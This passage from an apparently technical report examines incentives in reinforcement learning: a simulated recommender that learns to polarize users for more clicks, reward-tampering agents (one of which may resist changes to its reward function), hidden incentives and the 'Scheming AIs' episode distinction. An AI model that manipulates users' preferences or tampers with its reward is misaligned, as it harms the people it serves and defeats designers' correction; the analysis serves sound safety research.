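*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives an example of two people with the same click history but different interests. Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. It recommended the same three articles about student politics to both of them, and they each clicked all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same state for both, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click if it next recommends an article on federal politics.

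Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable to the causal influence diagram, $\theta^T_x$, for the user's interests at time $x$. They call it exogenous because it lies outside the agent's state. In this report's terms it is endogenous, since recommendations can change it. One arrow runs from $\theta^T_x$ to the next state $S_{x+1}$, because interests affect clicks and the state records clicks. Another runs from the recommendation $A_x$ to $\theta^T_{x+1}$, because what people read can change what interests them. Together these arrows create a path from a recommendation to a later reward:

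$$A_x \rightarrow \theta^T_{x+1} \rightarrow S_{x+2} \rightarrow R_{x+1}$$

A recommendation changes the user's interests, the new interests make the next recommendation more likely to get a click, and the click earns reward. Designers want the agent to use the path $A_x \rightarrow S_{x+1} \rightarrow R_x$, in which a recommendation earns its own click, but they may not want it to use the path through $\theta^T$.

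The path test of Everitt and colleagues does not require the agent to observe the variable. The control incentive is therefore unaffected when preferences are left out of the state, which only removes an arrow from preferences into the decision. Everitt and colleagues also define a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in a variable. Even a response incentive can remain when the state omits preferences, because preferences affect clicks and the agent uses clicks to choose its next recommendation.

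Kasirzadeh and Evans call the problem *user tampering* and define it at two levels:

- It is *learnable* if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the $\theta^T$ variables. That is, the algorithm can affect the variable, and doing so raises its expected reward.
- An algorithm *exploits* it if, in some state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one that the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

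Ward and colleagues similarly distinguish a control incentive from an intention, which depends on why an agent chose its policy. Despite its name, learnability is a property of the incentive, not the learning algorithm, so it is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider user tampering learnable in practically all leading recommenders based on reinforcement learning. Their diagram supports only the weaker claim that it can be learnable, since a path in the diagram means an incentive is possible but doesn't prove that one exists.

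Under this definition, exploitation need not harm anyone. A recommender that avoids gory pictures because they put people off the news would also exploit user tampering. The comparison can also mislead in practice, since two training runs may by chance choose different but equally good recommendations.

### How an agent learns to steer what it cannot see

Steering can increase the agent's total reward through this path, but the agent will learn to steer only if training credits the later reward to the earlier recommendation. The earlier two-day news feed example has $\gamma = 0.9$, a dry first day and readers who all start with low interest in politics. The designer has removed interest from the state.

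An agent that learns from two-day totals still chooses politics. Q-learning instead adds the reward for today's story to the estimated value of tomorrow's state. If the state contains only the day, that estimate is the same after either story, so the omission does hide the incentive to choose politics, and the agent chooses local news, which gets 0.2 more clicks on the first day.

Now suppose the state also records which story the feed showed yesterday. This record takes the place of the reader's interest, which the state still omits. Q-learning can then give the second day a different value after each story, so it chooses politics on the first day, just as it would if the state included that interest.

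Real recommenders usually have such a record. Ie and colleagues list past recommendations and responses among the main components of the state. So leaving a variable out of the state does not generally stop an agent that receives long-run reward from learning to steer that variable. The omission prevents this only if both the learning rule passes reward back through the state and the state contains no usable trace of the agent's past actions.

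### A recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simulation to test whether an agent would exploit this kind of incentive. The agent makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as early ones. The hidden variable $\theta^T$ consists of the user's three click probabilities, which start as follows for the five users in training.

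| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Centrists' click probabilities don't change. No click probability can exceed 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for a user to click everything from one side.

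The agent does not observe these probabilities. Its state contains six counts: how many posts it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user has clicked. The count of right-wing recommendations has the same role as yesterday's story in the news feed, since it indicates how far the agent has already pushed a left-wing user.

To see how much the agent can gain, suppose the factor is always 1.2 and ignore the slight discount. If the agent shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with four right-wing posts, it can expect only 0.4 clicks from them, but the probability of a click on a left-wing post rises to the cap of 0.75. Showing left-wing posts for the other 26 then adds 19.5 expected clicks, for a total of 19.9.

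The agent learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which helped it identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these rarely got clicks. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it mostly showed centrists the posts they already preferred. The agent went through the same phases with users it had not been trained on, including an "extremely left" user who began with a 0.5 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.05 chance of clicking any other post.

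Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy's rewards with those of two simpler recommenders. One always chose sources at random. The other chose at random for the first ten posts, then always used the source with the best click rate so far. They report that this second, "crude" baseline earned rewards similar to the learned policy's, and they find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy when safer policies did about as well.

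However, the baseline also polarizes users, by accident. On average, a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.2, three such posts raise a strong-left user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.69. The baseline's score therefore doesn't measure how well a recommender could do without polarizing anyone. For this user, the fairer comparison is the 12 clicks from showing only left-wing posts.

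### What the simulation can and cannot establish

The main limit on this evidence is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization into the simulator. They based the rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, but they made the effect much simpler and more dependable than in that research. In the simulator, every opposing post tends to strengthen the user's leaning, posts from the user's own side never change the user, and nobody leaves the platform in irritation. The experiment shows that an agent can find and use a means of influence when one exists, but not how strongly real recommendations change people.

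Within those limits, the case for exploitation is good. Their definition requires comparing the agent with one trained where recommendations don't affect preferences, and they don't report training one. But the centrists are a partial control, because the agent could not polarize them and didn't try. It is also hard to explain why an agent would spend a quarter of a session on posts with a 10% chance of a click, when others had at least a 30% chance, unless it gained something later.

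They chose a simple, table-based form of Q-learning because, unlike the deep networks used in industry, it provably converges towards the best policy. That guarantee requires the state to contain enough information to predict what comes next. The six counts fall slightly short because they leave out the order of events. A click on a left-wing post at the start suggests a strong-left user. After enough right-wing posts, strong-left and moderate-left users both click on left-wing posts at the maximum rate, so the same click no longer distinguishes them. Although the guarantee did not apply, the agent still learned to polarize users, and repeated training runs led to nearly the same strategy.

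Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest further tests with deep Q-learning, longer sessions, more sources, and users whose interests also change for outside reasons. These outside changes would make the agent's task harder, because the agent would have to distinguish them from the effects of its own posts.

### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that computes their reward. In one example, an agent in a grid world is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object, so an ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects everything.

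They propose several remedies:

- An agent can judge all future outcomes by its *current* reward function, so that it gains nothing by making later rewards more generous. One version of this agent takes into account that later changes to the function will alter its own behaviour, and may therefore try to prevent them. Another version ignores this and has no reason to interfere.
- An agent can treat the user's true goal as fixed but unknown and learn about it from the user.
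- An agent can follow the reward function that would have resulted if it had behaved according to a fixed, safe policy.

None of these directly helps with a recommender that polarizes its users, because the recommender doesn't change its reward function. A click is worth 1 before and after the user changes. If the agent evaluates the future with its current reward function, the expected total is still 19.9 clicks for polarizing the strong-left user and 12 for not doing so. Polarizing the user changes the probability that a recommendation leads to a click, which is part of the transition function, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as *transition tampering*.

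Learning the user's true goal, following a counterfactual reward function and using the version of the current-reward agent that anticipates changes all require that the hidden parameters do not affect the next state. In a recommender, the hidden parameters are the user's interests, which affect the clicks that make up the state. If designers removed the clicks and everything else in the state that those interests affect, the agent could no longer adapt to the individual user, but one trained on session totals could still learn which sequences of posts work on average. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore go too far when they argue that reinforcement learning would fail without this information. Learning a fixed goal has a further problem here, because the recommendations change the interests the agent is supposed to learn.

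The two papers classify the same behaviour differently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes", and would count this as reward tampering if the algorithm's intended task is to serve useful content. On that view, the user's reaction is part of the instrument that measures usefulness. For Kasirzadeh and Evans, the user is part of the environment and the reward function counts clicks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Markov decision process does not determine where the reward function ends and the environment begins. Under both descriptions, recommendations affect preferences, which in turn affect clicks, but a designer who treats the user's reaction as part of the measuring instrument may choose a remedy that leaves this path intact.

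Kasirzadeh and Evans see more promise in the version of the current-reward agent that ignores later changes, but only if designers reward predicted clicks instead of real ones, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper, instead penalizes preference changes that the system induces. Either way, designers need to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from those that would have happened anyway. If a user becomes interested in politics independently and the system keeps using an old model of the user's preferences, it will recommend too little political news.

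## Splitting the state into affected and unaffected parts

Separating what an agent causes from what would have happened anyway is easier if the designer can say in advance which parts of the world the agent cannot affect. One family of methods makes this controllability assumption explicit by dividing the state into exogenous and endogenous parts.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, write the state as $s = (e, x)$ and call $x$ exogenous if the transition function factorizes as

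$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\; P(e' \mid e, x, a)$$

This is the factorization used for the weather in the news feed, except that $x$ may also affect $e$. The first factor has to omit $e$ as well as the action, because otherwise the agent could change $x$ indirectly by changing $e$.

Their main example is a mobile phone network. The agent sets the signal threshold at which a phone can switch to another frequency band, and the reward is minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many people are using the network, which varies with news, special events and traffic accidents.

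### Dropping the exogenous reward

In the news feed, rain added the same number of clicks to both stories, so it cancelled out of the choice between them. Dietterich and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the expected reward is a sum of an exogenous part $m_{exo}(x)$ and an endogenous part $m_{end}(e,x,a)$. Then the best total the agent can achieve with $h$ steps left also splits in two:

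$$V(e,x;h) = V_{exo}(x;h) + V_{end}(e,x;h)$$

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, the agent picks the action that maximizes $m_{exo}(x) + m_{end}(e,x,a)$. The first term is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum. Now suppose the split holds with $h-1$ steps left. With $h$ steps left, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(e,x;h) = m_{exo}(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{exo}(x';h-1)] + \max_a \big\{ m_{end}(e,x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{end}(e',x';h-1)] \big\}$$

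The future exogenous value can move outside the maximum because the next exogenous state $x'$ depends only on the current one, $x$. The terms outside the maximum define $V_{exo}$ for $h$ steps, and the maximum defines $V_{end}$. Since $V_{exo}$ is the same under every policy, any policy optimal for the endogenous reward is also optimal for the full reward.

The condition that rewards add up is weaker than it seems, because the endogenous reward may also depend on $x$. A designer can subtract any function of $x$ from the reward and call the remainder endogenous. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect how $x$ changes. If they do, $V_{exo}$ can differ between policies, and dropping it can change which policy looks best.

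### When dropping it speeds up learning

The exogenous reward doesn't help the agent choose, but it can add noise. Suppose we estimate the value of a policy by averaging $N$ independent trials, and let $B$ be the total discounted reward in one trial. By Chebyshev's inequality, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \geq \frac{\mathrm{Var}[B]}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

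For the full reward, $B$ is the sum of an exogenous total $B_x$ and an endogenous total $B_e$, and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}[B_x] + \mathrm{Var}[B_e] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_x,B_e]$. Using the endogenous reward alone therefore lowers the required number of trials exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}[B_x] > -2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_x,B_e]$$

For example, if the exogenous and endogenous reward totals are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1, the full reward needs five times as many trials as the endogenous reward alone. But if both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.8, a high total in one tends to offset a low total in the other. The full reward then has a variance of only 0.4, and dropping the exogenous part multiplies the required trials by 2.5.

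This result is about an upper bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate one fixed policy. Dietterich and colleagues expect similar speedups when an agent is learning a policy, but they rely on experiments to support this.

### Discovering the split from data

Sometimes a designer can't say which variables are exogenous. Dietterich and colleagues therefore search for them in records of states, actions and next states. They look for the largest exogenous part $x$ that satisfies

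$$\hat{I}(x';\,[e,a] \mid x) < \epsilon$$

The left side estimates conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing $e$ and $a$ together reduces uncertainty about $x'$ when $x$ is already known. The true conditional mutual information is zero exactly when $P(x' \mid x,e,a) = P(x' \mid x)$.

In practice, they consider only linear combinations of the recorded variables and replace mutual information with partial correlation, which is easier to compute. Their "global" algorithm starts by labeling every dimension of the state exogenous, then lowers the number of exogenous dimensions until the data pass the test. A faster "stepwise" algorithm adds one dimension at a time. It searches for a combination that seems unrelated to the action and keeps it only if it also passes the test against $e$ and $a$ together.

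Partial correlation detects only linear relationships. If customers dislike any change from a shop's usual price, up or down, demand can depend on price even though the correlation between them is zero.

Once the algorithm has found $x$, it fits a linear model that predicts the reward from $x$. The agent then trains on the part of the reward that the model leaves unexplained.

For the phone network, Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Q-learning agents trained on the estimated endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of their improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up. The discovered splits also helped considerably in an artificial system that mixed 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables.

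The researchers designed another artificial problem to violate the variance condition, with $\mathrm{Var}[B_x]$ at 0.235 and $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}[B_x,B_e]$ at 0.388. As the theory predicts, an agent with the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one with the full reward. But agents that used a split discovered by the algorithms kept up with the full-reward agent, because the algorithms had found extra exogenous state that the researchers had not known about.

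These results support the variance analysis, but they are weaker evidence that the discovered labels are correct on real data, since nobody knew the true split for the phone network. Five days of records also can't show whether customers eventually leave a network that serves them badly.

### Exogenous variables can still affect the best action

In all these experiments, the agents still observed the whole state, including $x$. They may need $x$ because it appears in both the endogenous reward and the endogenous transition.

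Suppose rain gives a politics story 0.5 extra clicks and a local story 0.1. For a reader with low interest in politics, a myopic feed should show politics on wet days, when politics gets 0.8 clicks and local news gets 0.6. It should show local news on dry days, when local news gets 0.5 and politics gets 0.3. The feed has to respond to the weather but has no control incentive over it.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger assumption that exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous variables. Its model is called the ExoMDP. The paper's example is a person walking along a forest trail while birds fly overhead. The birds' flight follows patterns over time, but the walker can ignore it.

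This assumption allows a much larger reduction in the number of trials. Suppose the state has $d$ variables with $S$ possible values each, and at most $k$ of them are endogenous. A standard method needs a number of trials that grows with the total number of states, $S^d$. ExoRL, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, needs a number polynomial in $S^k$ and $\log d$. With 100 two-valued variables, three of them endogenous, $S^d$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ and $S^k$ is 8. ExoRL doesn't require the user to specify in advance which variables are endogenous.

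In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) object that both approaches filter out the exogenous process and so produce policies that ignore demand, a serious fault in a system that manages resources. The objection is right about the ExoMDP, which doesn't fit such problems. It is less fair to Dietterich and colleagues, who remove the exogenous reward but let the agent keep using $x$.

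### Replaying recorded inputs

Sinclair and colleagues use the exogenous variables as training data. In their main application, a cloud company assigns virtual machines to physical ones. They treat customers' requests as independent of these assignments "to a first-order approximation", since the choice of server rack doesn't directly affect what customers request next. They also assume that the company knows the reward function and how each assignment changes the remaining capacity, so the only unknown is the distribution of future requests.

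Under these assumptions, the designer can use requests recorded under one policy to test any other. The designer replays the requests, lets the new policy assign them and calculates the result. The agent doesn't have to try new actions on the real system.

The example of a sailor who has to choose a route before knowing the wind illustrates the advantage. The table gives the average trip duration.

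| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | – | 74.5 | 26.5 |

An agent that learns by trial and error must sail both routes many times to average out the wind. With hindsight, an agent can use each recorded wind to calculate the duration of both routes, including the one it didn't take.

*Hindsight learning* adds a planner that takes a whole recorded sequence and calculates the best decisions for it. The agent learns from the planner's values, averaged over many sequences. Copying the planner's most frequent choice would be a mistake here, because route 1 is best in hindsight 51% of the time, but only by 1, while route 2 is faster by 48 on average across all sequences.

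The averaged values can still be too optimistic in longer problems, because the planner makes later decisions with knowledge the agent won't have. Sinclair and colleagues call the resulting mismatch *hindsight bias* and prove that it is small for many resource problems.

With real request data from a large cloud provider, hindsight learning was the only method that consistently beat the rules already in use, by 0.1% to 5%. Even a 1% reduction in fragmented capacity can save such a provider about $100 million a year. The evaluation also replayed recorded requests, so it could not have revealed an effect of assignments on demand, such as customers going elsewhere after their requests failed.

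The three approaches differ in what they assume and what they save.

| Approach | Can exogenous variables affect reward? | What the designer must supply | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and colleagues | Yes | The split, or data from which to find it | Less noise in the reward |
| Efroni and colleagues | No | Limits on how many variables are endogenous and how hard their states are to reach | Few extra trials for each irrelevant variable |
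| Sinclair and colleagues | Yes | The split, the endogenous transitions and the reward function | No need to try out actions |

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) strengthen the case for the third approach in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* They prove that when the approach's assumptions hold, the agent doesn't need to explore. It can repeatedly estimate how the inputs evolve and take whatever action looks best. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. For problems with finitely many states, regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $|\Xi|$ exogenous states, grows no faster than $H^2|\Xi|\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or endogenous states.

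*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) also obtains bounds whose leading terms depend only on the number of exogenous states, and proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

*Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) also calculates gradients from stored records. In inventory control, for example, such a method can calculate how a slightly larger order would have changed later stock and costs. But the demand in each record is a fixed number, so its derivative with respect to the order is zero, and training gives the agent no credit for any effect its orders have on demand.

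The label "exogenous" also depends on how a designer writes the model. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* shows that any discrete Markov decision process can be represented as one with exogenous inputs. For the news feed, the designer could draw a random list each day of what the reader's interest would become after each possible story. The feed's choice determines only which entry takes effect, so the list is exogenous, though the reader's interest is still endogenous. A log would record only the entry for the story the feed showed, so nobody could use it to replay the day with a different story.

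### A price that changes demand

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) lists uncensored demand, cost and price as typical exogenous variables "in the absence of pricing decisions". Sales records are a censored measure of demand because they understate it whenever the shop runs out of stock. They therefore depend on the shop's earlier orders, even if demand itself doesn't.

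Suppose a shop extends such a system to set prices but forgets the proviso. Each season has two periods and starts with full demand. At full demand, a high price earns 10 and a low price earns 6. A high price in the first period halves demand, and therefore revenue, in the second. The shop has always charged low prices, so its records show full demand in every period.

| Prices | Predicted revenue with demand treated as exogenous | Actual revenue |
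|---|---|---|
| High, high | 20 | 15 |
| High, low | 16 | 13 |
| Low, high | 16 | 16 |
| Low, low | 12 | 12 |

The system chooses the high price twice, which is predicted to earn 20 but earns 15. Charging the low price first and then the high price would have earned 16. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to protect demand is present but hidden.

New records don't correct the mistake. Once the shop charges high prices, every season has full demand followed by half demand. Replaying these records gives 15 for two high prices, which is what the shop earns. For a low price followed by a high one, it gives 6 + 5 = 11, although the true figure is 16. The forecast is now accurate for the policy in use, so comparing it with revenue would not reveal the mistake.

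A learner that never explores would stay with high prices and lose 1 every season. Liang and colleagues prove a similar limit on their own method. If the reward function or the endogenous transitions are unknown, the loss from pure exploitation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

Learning from real seasons instead of replays doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the shop has tried both prices equally often at each level of demand, so average revenue is 8 at full demand and 4 at half demand. A designer who treats demand as exogenous subtracts these averages, as in the method of Dietterich and colleagues. A high price now scores +2 at full demand and +1 at half demand, while a low price scores −2 and −1. Two high prices total 3, and a low price followed by a high one totals 0. The agent therefore chooses two high prices, even though it observes how demand really changes. The theorem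 requires the total subtracted to be the same under every policy, but here it is 12 after a high first price and 16 after a low one.

### Variables that look exogenous because nobody pushed them

The mutual-information test would catch this mistake if the shop had varied its first price enough. The mutual information between the first price and second-period demand would be 1 bit if the shop charged each price in half the seasons, about 0.08 bits if it charged the high price in one season out of 100, and zero if it never charged the high price. In the last case, the test would classify demand as exogenous at any threshold, even though a high price would affect demand as much as in the other two cases.

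Partial correlation depends less on how rare high prices are when the effect is as regular as this one. When demand varies randomly, it too weakens as high prices become rarer. It can't detect any effect if the price never changes.

Choosing actions at random may not provide enough coverage either. Efroni and colleagues point out that an action might have a large effect only in a state that the agent has to plan to reach. Suppose customers tolerate occasional high prices but leave after ten in a row. If the shop sets each price by tossing a coin, the chance that any given ten periods will all have high prices is only 1 in 1,024.

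The agent must therefore explore to find out which variables it can affect, but it also needs to know these variables to explore efficiently. ExoRL alternates between exploring and identifying the variables. At each time step, it uses the policies it has found so far to reach a range of states, tests which variables its actions affect, and uses the results to build policies for the next step.

Certifying that a variable is exogenous can take an impractical amount of data, even with good exploration, because the agent's effect on it may be very small. ExoRL avoids this problem by certifying only endogenous variables, which it collects until it has enough to explore well.

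Dietterich and colleagues also assume exogeneity by default, since they search for the largest part of the state with no detectable dependence on the agent. This default is reasonable for maximizing reward, because a very small effect often makes little difference to reward, but it is poor for deciding whether a recommender influences its users. A slight shift in each reader's opinions may hardly affect clicks and still matter a great deal across millions of readers.

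Dietterich and colleagues leave open how best to explore in order to learn the split. Liang and colleagues' result that the agent doesn't need to explore assumes the split is correct, so it doesn't settle that question. If the split is wrong, an agent that doesn't explore may never collect the data that would expose the error. The designer then needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the variable works or a statistical test of whether deliberately varied actions affect the next state. Such a test also needs to run long enough for slow effects to appear, since a week of varied prices won't reveal customers who take months to leave.

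## Horizons, discounting and episode resets

Every reinforcement learning setup limits how far ahead rewards count, and that limit determines which slow effects an agent can learn to bring about. If customers take months to leave, the learning algorithm can miss their departure, just as a statistical test can.

### Rewards that come too late to count

An action at step $t$ gets credit for the rewards from then until the last step of the episode, $T$, each discounted by its distance:

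$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

If an action raises the reward $k$ steps later by $b$, its credit rises by $\gamma^k b$, or not at all if that step falls after $T$. With $\gamma = 0$, or in a contextual bandit, only $r_t$ counts, so an action gets no credit for its effect on later rewards.

An episode reset does the same to effects that last beyond the episode. Suppose the news feed trains on undiscounted episodes of one week, and a reader's interest in politics stays high once a story has raised it. For a reader with low interest, a politics story loses 0.2 clicks that day and adds 0.4 on each later day. Shown on the first day of the episode, the story gains a net 6 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 2.2 clicks. Shown on the seventh day, it counts as a loss of 0.2, because the extra clicks it brings throughout the following week fall in the next episode and are not credited to it.

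Resetting the episode removes an incentive only if the world resets too; otherwise, it just hides the incentive. A chess program starts each game with the pieces back in place, so nothing it does to the board in one game can help it in the next. But the reader's interest carries over from Sunday to Monday even if the training code resets the episode, so the incentive to raise it on Sunday remains.

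The code also has to apply the reset correctly. In Q-learning, this means setting the estimated value of the next state to zero at the end of an episode. If the program instead uses the value of the first state of the next session, actions in one session get credit for expected rewards in the next, and the agent can learn to prepare one session for the next. A short horizon can be a deliberate safety measure, as in MONA, or a convenience, as when engineers train a language model on single replies.

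### Discounting by the clock

The YouTube trial of SlateQ needed a horizon for people who might return to the homepage in an hour or in a month. Ie and colleagues discounted by elapsed time instead of by number of visits. If consecutive visits occur at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the later reward gets the relative weight

$$\gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

where $c$ sets the time scale. They also capped each user's history at $N$ days, after which nothing counted. They describe the trial without giving values for $\gamma$, $c$ or $N$, though together these numbers determine how much a person's later behaviour matters to the system. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, for example, the choice of $c$ has this effect:

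| Time scale $c$ | Weight of a visit 1 day later | 7 days later | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 7 days | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

With the shorter scale, a recommendation that put someone off the site a month from now would cost the system almost nothing.

Discounting by elapsed time also gives the agent an incentive to change the gap between visits. Suppose the next visit is worth 10 minutes of viewing whenever it happens. With $c$ at one day, that visit adds 9 minutes to the credit for today's recommendation if the user returns tomorrow, and 4.8 if the user returns in a week. A video that brings people back sooner therefore gets more credit, even if they don't watch for longer when they return. Under a fixed discount per visit, the next visit would add 9 minutes in either case.

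### Auto-induced distributional shift

A system with a short horizon still changes its users, and those users supply its later inputs. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor causes such a shift when it warns drivers and they brake, and in this case the shift is desirable. The predictor's inputs also shift if engineers train it on summer data and drivers then use it on snowy roads, but the weather causes that shift.

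In a recommender, the shift can take two forms. The system can change who uses it (*covariate shift*) by driving away users who are hard to predict, as in the earlier example of a hidden incentive. Articles may also change what a given reader wants to click (*concept shift*), which can make clicks easier to predict too. Much of machine learning assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Both shifts violate that assumption, but they can still happen in practice.

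### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two problems to find out which algorithms learn to exploit such shifts. The problems are so simple that an algorithm would almost certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. In each, an algorithm can score well either in the intended way or by changing later inputs, and it fails if it does the latter.

The first is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. The second number has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, or zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. The best prediction at any single step is zero for both, with a total expected error of $\sigma^2 + 1$. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current error and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next step's error.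 If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a learner that does this at every step lowers its total error per step from 2 to about 1.25. A learner passes the test if it keeps predicting zero for both numbers.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent cannot observe that action, and it receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
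| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its reward by 1/2 now and lowers it by 1 on the next step. Steady defection therefore earns −1/2 per step, while steady cooperation earns 0. An agent that discounts the next step by $\gamma$ should cooperate when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The designers set $\gamma$ to 0 and want to see defection, because cooperation here means giving up reward now to improve the agent's own future inputs.

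Plain myopic learners almost always passed. They used ordinary gradient descent in the prediction test and REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, in the dilemma.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel, and an outer loop compares them after every interval of $T$ steps. The outer loop overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The learners remained fully myopic, and the outer loop ranked them on the same measure, their reward or loss on the last step of the interval. Learners in large populations now often failed both tests. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Failures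 were also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select.

### How selection restores a longer horizon

One mechanism is simple. The outer loop compares learners after several steps, so their earlier actions have already affected the rewards it compares. An agent that cooperates with a steady probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

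per step, where the first term comes from its previous action and the second from its present one. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Gradient steps inside the interval push each agent towards defection, while the outer loop keeps copying the agents that have resisted.

This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training also revealed the incentive when $T$ was 1. Krueger and colleagues attribute these cases to correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward, even though cooperating now lowers that reward.

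They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defection. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. On the next step the second agent earns 1/2, but the first now follows its own defection and earns −1/2. If we continue with the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2, and the outer loop replaces them one after the other with copies of cooperators, so defection never spreads beyond two agents. The same rules also stop a lone cooperator from spreading through a population of defectors, because it earns −1 on its first step and is replaced first. So with $T$ at 1, the outcome depends heavily on which agents the population happens to contain.

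Two control experiments separated the mechanisms. In one, REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer loop and maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected from the first mechanism.

The other used Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer loop. The agent kept an average reward for each action and chose the action with the higher average, except that a tenth of the time it chose at random. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent usually repeats its previous action. When it switches to defection, it gains 1/2 once and then loses 1/2 on each further defection, until the average for defecting falls below the average for cooperating. While it cooperates, it mostly earns 0. In 3 of 5 runs, the two averages stayed close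 and the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time.

This failure is real but depends on how the run starts. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included the first five, 10 failed. All of them began with an artificial memory of one bad defection and with cooperation as the previous action. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues have not proved that it lasts indefinitely.

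*Scheming AIs* (2023) cites the Q-learning result as a reason to distinguish the "intuitive episode", the span a designer has in mind, from the "incentivized episode", the span over which training puts pressure on the model. It says that outer loops of selection can also make the two differ, and recommends checking the details of the training process before assuming they coincide.

### A recommender and a remedy

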